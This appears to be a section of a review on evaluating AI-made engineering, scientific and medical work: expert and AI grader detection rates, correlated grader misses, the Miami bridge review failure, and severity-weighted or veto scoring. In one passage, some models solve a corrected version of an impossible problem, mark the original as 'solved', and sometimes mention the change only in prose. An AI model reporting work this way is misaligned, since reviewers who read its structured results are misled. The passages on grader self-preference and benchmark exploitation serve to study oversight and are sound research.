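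*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes checks at three levels. The first compares the calculation software with known solutions, such as the formula above, and requires an error of less than 1%. The second tests whether the AI has built the structural model correctly from the parameters it received. The third compares the results with the limits in the building code. These checks would catch a misread span or an overloaded beam, but they can't account for a tank that the original brief left out.

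Errors at the first level occur in ordinary engineering software. CROSS (2026), a British scheme for confidential reports about structural safety, published a case in which analysis software contained the wrong properties for a steel section. A calculation using that section would be wrong even if the engineer entered everything correctly. *Digital reflections*, from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), reviewed more than 900 CROSS reports and found that 43% involved digital processes and 22% involved calculation errors. These percentages describe the problems people chose to report, so they aren't error rates for structural designs.

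Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, tested whether 14 models would reject a brief that describes something impossible. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and one with a single change that made the described state impossible. The impossible versions included a beam carrying more than its collapse load and a turbine disc spinning faster than its bursting speed. Two independent solution methods had to agree on every answer, and a program graded the replies.

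In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version, a gauge shows that end moving down by 2.84 mm. A careful engineer would stop and ask about the gauge.

Models that solved more of the sound problems generally also rejected more of the impossible ones, with some large exceptions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 sound problems but rejected only 7 of the 30 impossible ones, while GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30.

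The misses by some recent models matter more for reviewers. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems between them. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and marked the original as "solved". Five of those replies mentioned the correction only in the prose, so a reviewer who read only the structured result would miss it. AI raters judged whether each reply mentioned the flaw, and numerical checks confirmed which problem the model had solved.

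Yang and Wang scored the dangerous cases separately, which few other engineering tests do. The benchmark in *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) uses scripts to mark each design out of 100, and also records a pass or fail. A design can earn partial credit without meeting every requirement, so the numerical score has the same weakness as a rubric that gives safety too few points. *CivilCADBench* (2026) compares a model's civil engineering drawings with the original designers' files. This can catch departures from the original, but not hazards present in both.

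*BIM-Edit* (2026) tests edits to digital building models, where a mistake might affect a load-bearing wall or a fire-rated partition. It warns that a high score isn't evidence that an AI system is ready for unsupervised work on safety-critical designs.

Building codes seem well suited to automatic checking because many of their rules are numerical, such as a minimum width for an escape route. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025) proposes using a language model to turn regulations into scripts that check a design as the architect works. This saves someone from writing each rule by hand, but a mistake in a script would affect every building it checks. If the script sets the minimum width too low, it will approve escape routes that are too narrow.

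### How well do engineers check calculations?

For *Human error in structural reliability IV*, published in the 1980s, Stewart and Melchers planted several mistakes in a set of wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and gave it to practising structural engineers to check. They compared detection with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time the engineer spent checking. The results didn't fit the existing mathematical models of checking, which Stewart and Melchers judged too simple.

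In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) distinguished three kinds of checking: engineers checking their own work, a detailed check by someone else, and a quick overview. They surveyed professionals about the last two, but their self-checking data came from undergraduates reassessing their own exam answers. Self-checking by experienced engineers may be quite different.

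A simulation in *Error control in member design* suggests that imperfect checking can still be useful. In the simulated design of a sloping roof beam for a steel-framed building, two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures due to human error. Checks that caught between 60% and 90% of errors were the most effective. These are a model's assumptions and results, not measured detection rates.

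The arithmetic is simple if the checks are independent. When each check catches a share *c* of the errors, the share that escapes *n* checks is

$$\text{escaped}=(1-c)^n$$

Suppose two checkers both skip the connections, where a fifth of the errors are, and each catches 90% of the errors elsewhere. Each catches 72% of all errors, but together they miss 20.8%, compared with about 8% for two independent checks that each catch 72%. Nearly all of the missed errors are in the connections, so a third checker who also skipped them would hardly help.

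Savoie and Frey, in *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*, planted a known mistake in a model that engineers then used to explore design options. Researchers could run similar experiments on AI-made designs, but nobody seems to have tried this with a schematic or structural design.

### The Florida International University bridge

On March 15, 2018, a 174-foot span of an unfinished pedestrian bridge in Miami fell onto a road with traffic on it, killing six people. An independent firm had reviewed the design, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the firm had missed a fatal error (*Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street*, 2019).

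The span was a concrete truss, with slanting members joining a deck below to a canopy above. Near the north end, one of these members pushed outwards against the deck, like the foot of a ladder sliding away from a wall. The builders had cast the deck first and the member later, so the joint needed enough steel across it to stop the member from sliding. The designer, FIGG, underestimated the force on the joint and overestimated its strength. The design provided 4.8 square inches of steel but, according to a check after the collapse, needed about 13 more.

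Florida's rules required an outside firm to review such an unusual bridge. The state's manual called for a "comprehensive, thorough independent verification of the original work", done with different software from the designer's. It listed what reviewers had to confirm, including the design results and compliance with bridge standards, but it didn't specifically require them to check every connection.

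The reviewing firm, Louis Berger, built its own computer model of the finished bridge as a single structure and calculated the forces within the members. It didn't analyse the connections between members, which included the faulty joint. Nor did it analyse the stages of construction, and the bridge fell before it was finished.

Louis Berger originally bid $110,000 for the review and planned to take ten weeks. After FIGG received lower bids, the two firms agreed on $61,000 and seven weeks for the same scope of work. The engineer who did the review later told investigators that he had suggested analysing the connections, but that he and the designer hadn't agreed on the budget and time for it.

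The reviewer didn't check the part of the design that contained the error, though he may have been supposed to. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reduced the contract's scope, and the applicable standards also called for an analysis of the construction stages. Louis Berger still signed letters certifying that the plans had been independently reviewed and met the requirements. Someone who read only those letters couldn't have known that nobody had checked the connections.

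The firm also lacked the state's approval to review complex concrete bridges, although the state's website mistakenly listed it as approved. A qualified firm might have insisted on analysing the joints, or it might have made the same cuts.

The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause and the inadequate review as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the collapse might have been prevented if the manual had required a qualified reviewer to check the forces at every joint. Adding that requirement is similar to adding a missing criterion to a rubric. One way to find the missing criterion is to do a hazard analysis that starts from the ways a bridge can fail.

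The defect became visible on February 24, when a crack appeared at the joint as workers removed the temporary supports. The cracking grew much worse after they put the span in place, but FIGG's engineer failed to recognise what it meant. On the day of the collapse, workers were tightening steel rods in the member above the joint, which increased the force pushing the joint outwards.

People designed and reviewed this bridge without AI, and one disaster isn't enough to estimate how often reviews fail. But it shows that a review can use independent software, produce sound results for what it examines, and still leave out the part that matters. An expert grader who checks an AI-generated structural design against a list of member forces could miss the same kind of error.

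### Procedures for laboratories and workplaces

Tests of laboratory safety mostly measure whether a model recognises hazards, not whether an expert notices when the model has missed one. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests models on recognising hazards and planning safe actions in laboratories, where some dangers, such as transparent glassware, are hard to see. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes safety controls for automated laboratories, cites an earlier benchmark in which models frequently failed to identify hazardous situations. Neither paper reports how often scientists catch dangerous errors when checking AI-written experimental plans.

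*Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (Uddin, 2026) is a more detailed study of AI-written safety calculators for construction sites. Three models wrote 450 small programs in response to requests in the style of safety managers, foremen and construction workers. One foreman-style request was for an app to tell whether a 15-foot trench needed a shield. About 85% of the programs ran, but about 45% of those, or roughly 38% of all the programs, gave wrong results without any warning.

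An AI grader judged whether the programs applied US workplace safety rules correctly, and people partly validated its verdicts. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish dangerous mistakes from overcautious ones. A calculator that understates the clear space needed below a worker on a safety line could get someone killed, while one that overstates it mainly causes inconvenience. The models were small and old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the 45% probably overstates the rate for current leading models. But a foreman who can't read code would struggle to spot the mistake in either case.

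A survey by TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, provides some evidence about procedures already in use. The company polled 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and skilled trades in September 2026. According to EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026), 20% said they had witnessed an adverse outcome linked to an error in an AI-written safety document, and 36% said they had seen such a document with faults like outdated requirements or missing steps.

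The 20% includes much more than injuries. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, gives the breakdown:

| Outcome that workers reported seeing | Share |
|---|---|
| Near miss | 11% |
| Minor injury | 7% |
| Failed inspection | 6% |
| Damage to equipment or property | 5% |
| Serious injury | 3% |

These shares add up to more than 20% because some workers reported more than one outcome.

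The survey records what workers believe they saw. Nobody examined the documents or investigated the incidents to confirm that an AI error had caused them, and several workers could have described the same accident. The 20% figure also looks high. Of the 399 workers who knew how their employer produced safety documents, 51%, or about 200, said their employer used AI. If the 20% refers to all 514 respondents, about 100 reported an adverse outcome, half as many as knew that their employer used AI for these documents. Some may have seen the error at another company, but others may have blamed AI for a bad procedure it didn't produce.

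TRADESAFE also has a commercial interest in workplace safety concerns, although that doesn't make its figures wrong.

The answers about review are probably more informative, even though they are also perceptions. Among company leaders, 74% said someone independently reviewed AI-written safety documents before use, but only 23% of safety professionals and 36% of frontline workers said the same. The groups may work at different companies, and some frontline workers may not see reviews that do take place. The safety professionals' answers are harder to discount, since they are the most likely to do the reviewing.

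## Can AI graders find the errors that experts miss?

AI graders find some errors that experts miss. But in two recent tests on scientific papers, even the best graders missed roughly 20–30% of the errors researchers had planted. Most of the planted errors would not injure anyone, and the few tests that include dangerous errors are mainly in medicine.

### What an AI grader receives and returns

An AI grader is usually an ordinary language model given instructions on what to judge and how to answer. Its prompt normally includes the original request, any reference files and the work being graded. Some graders can also run code or look things up.

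A grader with a rubric returns a verdict on each criterion, often with a short reason. In a free search, the prompt asks for errors, and the grader lists them, ideally with the location of each. A free search can find errors that no criterion covers, such as the missing insulation in the heating controller. But to turn the list into a score, somebody still has to decide which errors are genuine and how much each one matters.

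### GDPval's automated grader

The AI grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built for GDPval is based on GPT-5 and makes the same side-by-side comparisons as the experts. It returns 1 if it prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if it prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The researchers measured its agreement with an expert as

$$\text{agreement}=\mathbb{E}\left[1-|H-G|\right]$$

where *H* is the expert's verdict, *G* is the grader's, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. Identical verdicts count as 1, opposite ones as 0, and a tie against a preference as one half.

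The grader's agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%, while the experts' agreement with one another averaged 70.8%. The gap is small, but a grader that answered "tie" every time without opening a file would score at least 50%. Agreement was also lower for the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. The figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably, for example when they needed internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

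Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a grader finds what experts overlook. Suppose ten of 100 deliverables are dangerous, and the experts fail four of those and pass everything else. Three imaginary AI graders would compare with them as follows:

| AI grader | Dangerous deliverables caught | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the experts | 4 of 10 | 100% |
| Passes everything | 0 of 10 | 96% |
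| Fails exactly the ten dangerous ones | 10 of 10 | 94% |

The perfect grader agrees with experts the least, even less than the grader that passes everything. Training a grader to imitate experts could therefore teach it to overlook the errors they miss.

The same problem arises when experts supply the "correct" answers for a test. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a panel of senior pharmacists decided which of 213 prescriptions were faulty. The panel later rechecked prescriptions it had passed but others had flagged, and found that three were faulty. Until then, the scoring had counted those correct flags as false alarms.

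### One hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Planted errors avoid this difficulty. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. The best of 11 AI systems, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the 11 systems caught 93.

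The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about reporting every measure. Without them, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

The 71% depends heavily on which errors Litvak chose. The models found the first batch too easily, so Litvak replaced it with subtler errors. Litvak also used a model to match the systems' comments to the planted errors, and checked only some of the matches.

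Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, so well over 400 had nothing to do with the planted errors. Some of these may describe real faults in the original papers, and others may be wrong. Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, so a high detection rate may partly reflect the number of comments a system made.

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of the 90 errors planted in AI research papers. People also examined 316 problems that the checker had reported in unaltered papers and confirmed 83.2% of them.

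In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), by contrast, AI code reviewers accepted only about 1% of buggy programs but rejected 14–16% of sound ones. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, such a reviewer would reject nearly all 10, along with 13 or 14 of the 90 sound ones.

### Which errors do AI reviewers catch?

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and tested 12 AI systems. The errors concerned citations (misreporting what a cited paper found), numbers, mathematics, or general matters such as contradictions between sections. Each altered copy of a paper had four errors, and the systems also reviewed an unaltered copy.

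The table shows detection rates for three of the strongest systems. GPT-5.5 answered in a single pass, and Claude Code is an agent that can run programs. Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves, combines several models with required checks, including reading the cited papers.

| Papers | System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
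| Astrophysics | Claude Code | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| Astrophysics | Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Machine learning | Claude Code | 60% | 87% | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Machine learning | Skepthical | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |

Citation errors were the hardest to catch, probably because the evidence against them is in another document. Claude Code could download the cited astrophysics papers but never did. Requiring Skepthical to read cited papers gave it no advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models were already familiar with much of that literature. An evaluator who wants an AI grader to check a drug dose or a component rating against its source should therefore require it to do so, especially in an obscure field.

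Zubeldia and colleagues also graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant. They call this severity, but it is closer to visibility, because a wrong second decimal counts as subtle whether it concerns a galaxy or a drug dose. These are the average detection rates for all but the weakest systems:

| Type of error | Astrophysics: subtle / clear / blatant | Machine learning: subtle / clear / blatant |
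|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9% / 13% / 24% | 22% / 31% / 52% |
| Numbers | 54% / 59% / 72% | 57% / 70% / 71% |
| Mathematics | 47% / 40% / 59% | 55% / 59% / 64% |
| General | 54% / 41% / 69% | 71% / 45% / 81% |

The systems caught blatant errors most often in every row, but they still missed many of them. Among general errors, they caught "subtle" ones more often than "clear" ones because the subtle ones were things like typos. The clear ones included mismatches between a paper's methods and its results, which matter more than typos.

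Longer instructions helped Claude Code catch many more of the astrophysics errors. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught 29% and wrote no programs to check the calculations. With nearly 6,000 words of instructions, it caught 61% and wrote 21 such programs. With 471 words, it caught 53%, but 17% of its flags on the unaltered papers were false, compared with 3.5% with the longest prompt.

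Those percentages are shares of flags, not of sound papers. On astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of flags were false for 10 of the 12 systems, and the two exceptions were small open-weight systems. Flags for mathematical errors were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of them were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine learning papers. AI judges decided most of these cases, and the researchers' human check covered only detection, in one paper.

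### Twenty-four runs, eight cases

Small tests of AI graders can easily mislead. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) planted defects in eight pieces of code and had several AI review methods examine each piece three times. When the models revised their findings in a second pass, they caught the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 for a single pass. If the 24 runs were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only 1.7% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold.

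But the runs weren't independent. A method that missed a defect once tended to miss it all three times, and in 21 of the 32 combinations of case and method the three runs had the same result. When Kwon treated each case as one observation, the two-pass method did better on five cases, worse on none and equally well on three. The probability that five differences all point the same way by chance is

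$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5=6.25\%$$

which is above the threshold. A comparison with an outside tool went the same way, from 1.9% to 10.9%, so Kwon withdrew both claims.

Results also varied a lot by chance. Three sets of first-pass reviews with identical prompts found 14, 15 and 20 of 24. More repeats of the same eight cases wouldn't solve the problem. Kwon estimates that the study needed 12 to 25 cases. For an evaluator with a fixed budget, it is usually better to plant many different errors than to test a few errors many times.

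### When does a second grader help?

Two graders who each find 60% of the errors find 84% together if their misses are independent, but still only 60% if they miss exactly the same ones. When misses are correlated, the formula for independent checks gains a second term. For two graders with the same detection rate *c*, the share of errors that escapes both is

$$\text{escaped}=(1-c)^2+\varphi\,c(1-c)$$

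where $\varphi$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 when the misses are independent to 1 when they coincide.

AI graders are often well short of independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine AI judges was 0.39. At that level, the two graders in the example would find about 75% together. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 51 in 1,000, where independence would predict fewer than one. The study converts the correlation into an effective number of judges:

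$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

For nine judges, this gives the equivalent of about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. Using different model families or prompts didn't eliminate the shared errors. An evaluator who treats ten passes as ten independent confirmations will be much too confident.

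Pooling lists of errors can still help a lot. It raised Litvak's count of caught errors from 71 to 93. But seven in 100 errors escaped all 11 systems, whereas only about one in 6,500 would have if the systems' misses had been independent. Running the same model three times found no new errors.

Graders that work differently may complement each other better than similar ones. In the astrophysics papers, whether Skepthical caught an error in a number or citation was almost uncorrelated with whether Claude Code did. Separately, they caught 80% and 91% of the numerical errors, so together they would have caught about 98%.

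Pooling graders' flags also pools their false alarms. Suppose the two graders in the example each flag 10% of sound work, independently. If one flag is enough to send a deliverable to an expert, they catch 84% of errors and flag 19% of sound work. If both must flag it, they catch only 36% of errors but flag only 1% of sound work. For dangerous errors, catching 84% is usually worth the extra checking, provided the expert has time for it.

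A person and an AI system may be a better pair than two AI systems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The human reviewers had not raised about 26% of the AI reviewers' points, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. These new, correct points were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than the points people had also raised.

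### Experts with and without AI

An AI model has outperformed radiologists at finding errors in the text of radiology reports. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three radiologists and the model Qwen3 on 300 reports containing 335 real errors, such as "left" for "right". Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, taking about 6 seconds per report. The radiologists found and correctly classified 45–67%, taking about a minute per report. Neither Qwen3 nor the radiologists saw the scans, so the test covered only errors detectable from the text. The study also didn't grade how dangerous each error was.

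Other radiology results are less favourable. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of errors, about the same as radiologists, but only 53% of errors involving added content, compared with 89% for the best radiologist. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested these two older models without giving them worked examples.

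Three studies compare people alone, AI alone and people using AI. The fourth column below shows what a person and an AI would catch if they searched independently and kept everything either found.

| Errors | People alone | AI alone | If independent | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 faulty prescriptions, real (Liu and colleagues) | 55% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 29 prescribing errors that could cause serious harm, constructed (Ong and colleagues) | About 44% | 52% | 73% | 66% |
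| Faults planted in programs (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*) | 50% | 42% | 71% | 50% |

In the study by Liu and colleagues, two junior pharmacists worked with a small model that received the package insert for each drug. The AI alone flagged 9.9% of sound prescriptions, the pharmacists alone 6%, and the pharmacists with AI 3.3%. Using the AI cut review time from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes per prescription, not counting the model's running time. The pharmacists dismissed ten of the AI's 15 false alarms, accepted the other five, and overrode one correct warning.

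Nearly a third of those prescriptions were faulty. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% were faulty, about two thirds of the AI's flags would be false alarms, which could lead a busy pharmacist to ignore the flags.

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit with harder cases. Six pharmacists looked for 91 errors in 40 invented patient histories. They caught 46% alone and 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their accuracy on dosing errors fell from 52% to 43% when they used the AI.

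Liu and colleagues found the opposite for dosing errors, with detection rising from 5 of 11 to all 11. The numbers are small, but the package inserts are a plausible reason. Liu's model was given the permitted dose, while Ong's relied on its training. Ong's patients were also more complicated, and many needed adjustments that can't be determined from a package insert alone.

AI help doesn't always save time either. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers saved no time when they began with a review written by ChatGPT. They kept most of its comments, concentrated on the lines it had flagged, and found few of the planted faults it had missed. In a legal study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), however, an assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than a quarter. Even when experts recognise an AI judge's mistake, they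 may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), they caught 44% of planted mistakes, with 10% false alarms, but rarely revised their own ratings.

The code review researchers suggest showing developers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. That should make the two searches more independent. If they had been fully independent in this experiment, the combined detection rate would have been about 71% instead of 50%. ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2024, but a better AI review could also make developers less likely to look for errors it missed.

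## How can an evaluation be weighted by possible harm?

Once someone finds a dangerous error, the evaluator has to decide how much it should count. The evaluator can subtract points for it, add it to a total weighted by severity, fail the whole deliverable, or publish a separate rate of dangerous errors. This choice can reverse the ranking of two systems even when graders find the same errors in both.

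Weighting errors by harm has no effect on the ones graders miss. If graders notice 40% of dangerous errors, a 50-point penalty lowers a system's score by only 20 points per dangerous error on average. A heavier penalty can make a ranking worse, because it lowers the score of a system with obvious errors more than that of a system whose equally dangerous errors are well hidden.

### Negative points

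In the HealthBench example, an unsafe dose took 10 points off a reply's total. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI clinicians, calculates scores in the same way but gives larger penalties for more severe errors. Errors range from S1, such as an irrelevant remark, to S4, a critical error.

The main weakness is that good work elsewhere can make up for the penalty. This becomes easier as the rubric gets longer, because a ten-point penalty is a third of the available points on a 30-point rubric but only a tenth on a 100-point one.

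Many benchmarks also raise negative scores to zero. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this when grading AI agents on 11 long projects, including contract drafting and drug safety reporting. Once a project's score reaches zero, further errors can't lower it. GAPS and DeliverBench therefore add a stronger rule for the worst cases. In GAPS, any S4 error sets the score to zero, and in DeliverBench a "fatal gate" sets the whole project's score to zero.

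### NOHARM's severity scale

A severity-weighted total adds up the errors, each weighted by its severity. The most developed example is NOHARM, a benchmark of medical advice from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It uses 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each question has a list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, with 4,249 actions in all.

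Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every action on a nine-point scale without seeing one another's ratings. The scale runs from actions that would harm the patient if taken to actions that would harm the patient if omitted. Both kinds of harm are graded as mild, moderate or severe, following World Health Organization definitions.

The menu lets evaluators count omissions. If the specialists agree that a patient needs an urgent test, a plan without it contains an error, which has a severity as a dangerous prescription does. But the candidate actions on the menu came from eight AI models, and doctors then merged and checked them, so a vital step that none of the models suggested could be missing.

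In the first version, the safety score for a case was

$$\text{safety}=1-\frac{\min\left(w_{\text{sev}},\ \sum_h w_h c_h\right)}{w_{\text{sev}}}$$

where $c_h$ is the number of errors at severity level *h*, $w_h$ is the weight for that level, and $w_{\text{sev}}$ is the weight of a severe error. The researchers later settled on weights of 1 for a mild error, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a severe one. With those weights, a plan with one moderate error and four mild ones scores 1 − 12/24, or 50%. One severe error brings the score to zero, but so do three moderate ones, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which happened.

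A revision in mid-2026 changed the main score to a weighted F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, both weighted by severity. *Precision* is the share of the plan's recommendations that the doctors rated appropriate, and *recall* is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Suppose a patient needs three actions, and omitting any of them would cause severe harm. A plan recommends all three, plus one action that would cause severe harm. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 72/96, or 75%. As with negative points, the good advice makes up for the dangerous advice, and the plan's F1 is 86%.

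### What NOHARM found

Wu and colleagues also report how many cases contain at least one severe error, a count that good advice can't lower. In the first version, the 31 models made such an error in about 9% to 22% of cases, and a control that only offered reassurance made one in about 29%.

The two worst models did worse than doing nothing when errors are counted instead of cases. Each made about 40 severe errors over the 100 cases, compared with 29 for the control. They still had severe errors in fewer cases than the control, because several of their errors fell in the same cases.

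Omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors and about half of all their harmful errors. The share among severe errors is partly due to the menus of actions, which offered more ways to cause severe harm by leaving something out than by doing something. When a control picked actions at random, omissions made up 63.9% of its severe errors, so the models do lean towards omission, but less than the 76.6% suggests.

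In the revised version, severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of them were omissions. Doing nothing led to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 29% in the earlier version. Doing nothing can't have become more dangerous, so the two versions' rates aren't comparable. The researchers warn that the rates describe their selected cases and are not estimates for ordinary practice.

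The news article *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that 76.6% of harmful errors were omissions, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the study and applies only to severe errors. The article also mentions 1,100 real cases, but the study used 100, plus ten altered versions of each.

Doximity Ask, an assistant for doctors, ranked first. The chief executive of a competitor, OpenEvidence, objected that a rigorous study wouldn't let AI systems with perfect memories ask for retests. The researchers had published both the original and repeat results for a system that asked for a retest. They also built two systems that exploited the publicly released cases. Those systems did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones, a pattern none of the evaluated models showed.

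### Veto criteria

A veto criterion stops good work from making up for a dangerous error. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, uses one in a test of 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an acquisition offer. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones, and the score is

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if any mandatory criterion fails}\\ 0.40+0.35\,g+0.25\,i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

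where *g* and *i* are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the work meets. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. Work that scored zero still met roughly half of the other criteria, so an ordinary average would have given it a middling grade.

Examinations for people have long had rules that fail a candidate for one serious error, whatever the total score. In Britain's practical driving test, a candidate can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but fails for one serious or dangerous fault. Skill sheets for US emergency medical technicians give points for each step of a procedure but also list critical criteria, such as failing to control severe bleeding in time. A candidate who does any of these fails the station regardless of points.

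*SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, recommends that law examiners define "cardinal errors" in advance. It also recommends judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision. Otherwise, a candidate can lose marks at every later step because of one early mistake. A severity-weighted total can also penalize the same mistake repeatedly if graders count each of its consequences as a new error.

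A veto can't single out harmful errors if every criterion carries one. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday agent tasks, labels each criterion as "correctness" or "safety", but an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. In 77 of the tasks, some criteria only check that the answer names the files the agent used, so an agent that omits a file name fails the task just as one that takes a harmful step does.

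A softer rule caps the score instead. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, failing a "gate" gives a run zero, while failing a "blocker" caps its score below full credit. If the cap were 60%, a program that would otherwise earn 95% would get 60%, but one that would otherwise earn 55% would still get 55%. The cap therefore lowers the score for a serious fault only when the rest of the work is good enough to score above it.

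### Finding the criteria before grading starts

An evaluator needs to know which errors deserve a veto before seeing any deliverables. A *hazard analysis* provides a method. The analyst lists what the thing has to do, how each function can fail, what harm would follow, and what evidence a grader would need to rule the failure out. For the heating controller, the start of such an analysis might look like this:

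| Function | How it can fail | Harm | What the grader must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power the 5-volt circuit from the mains | A conducting path joins the two sides | Fatal shock from the probe socket | Every link between the sides goes through a part rated for safe separation |
| Cut the supply after a short circuit | Fuse missing, too large or in the neutral wire | Fire, or live parts after the fuse blows | A fuse of the right rating in the live wire, ahead of every other part |
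| Keep live parts away from the user | A loose wire touches a metal case with no earth | Fatal shock from the case | A wire from the plug's earth pin to the case |
| Switch the pump | Relay contacts overheat | Fire | The relay's rating and the pump's starting current, from their datasheets |
| Measure the temperature | A broken probe looks like a warm room | Cold house, possibly burst pipes | A circuit that can tell a broken probe from a warm one |

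The first four rows become veto criteria because those failures could kill someone. The last row can stay an ordinary criterion with points. Rubric A had no criterion for the first row, and the relay's rating was only a quality criterion worth 12 points.

The last column also shows what a grader can't check. Safe separation depends partly on the distance between copper tracks on the circuit board, which a schematic doesn't include. The evaluator must ask for the board layout or record that nobody has checked this hazard.

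Maloo used a similar method for a task in which a manager wants a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. The engineer has sued a previous employer and is the only person who understands three critical systems. For each usual element of such a plan, Maloo asked how the engineer could use it in court. A goal like "participate in code reviews" depends on other people, so the engineer could argue that colleagues refused to cooperate. Maloo therefore added a mandatory criterion that every goal must be one the engineer can meet alone. All the leading models wrote conventional plans and scored zero.

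The harm there is legal, and a lawyer might dispute some of the criteria. But Maloo's test for a finished rubric would work in any field. A rubric is too easy if a deliverable could contain the predicted mistakes and still meet every mandatory criterion. An evaluator can apply the test by writing a deliberately dangerous schematic and grading it. Rubric A would have failed, because the schematic without separation received full marks under it.

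A list of functions still doesn't cover dangers in material that nobody asked for. For example, no row of the table applies if the schematic's notes include an instruction for the householder to test the probe with the cover off and the power on.

### A separate hazard review

To catch such dangers, an evaluator can have a specialist read the whole deliverable only to look for harm. The specialist gets the request, the reference files and the hazard analysis, but not the quality score, since a high score might suggest the work is sound. The specialist then lists each hazard, where it is and how bad the harm could be.

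The best reason to expect this to work comes from code review. In the experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, reviewers were far better at finding planted vulnerabilities when they were told to look for security problems. Nobody seems to have tested a similar instruction on expert graders of AI work.

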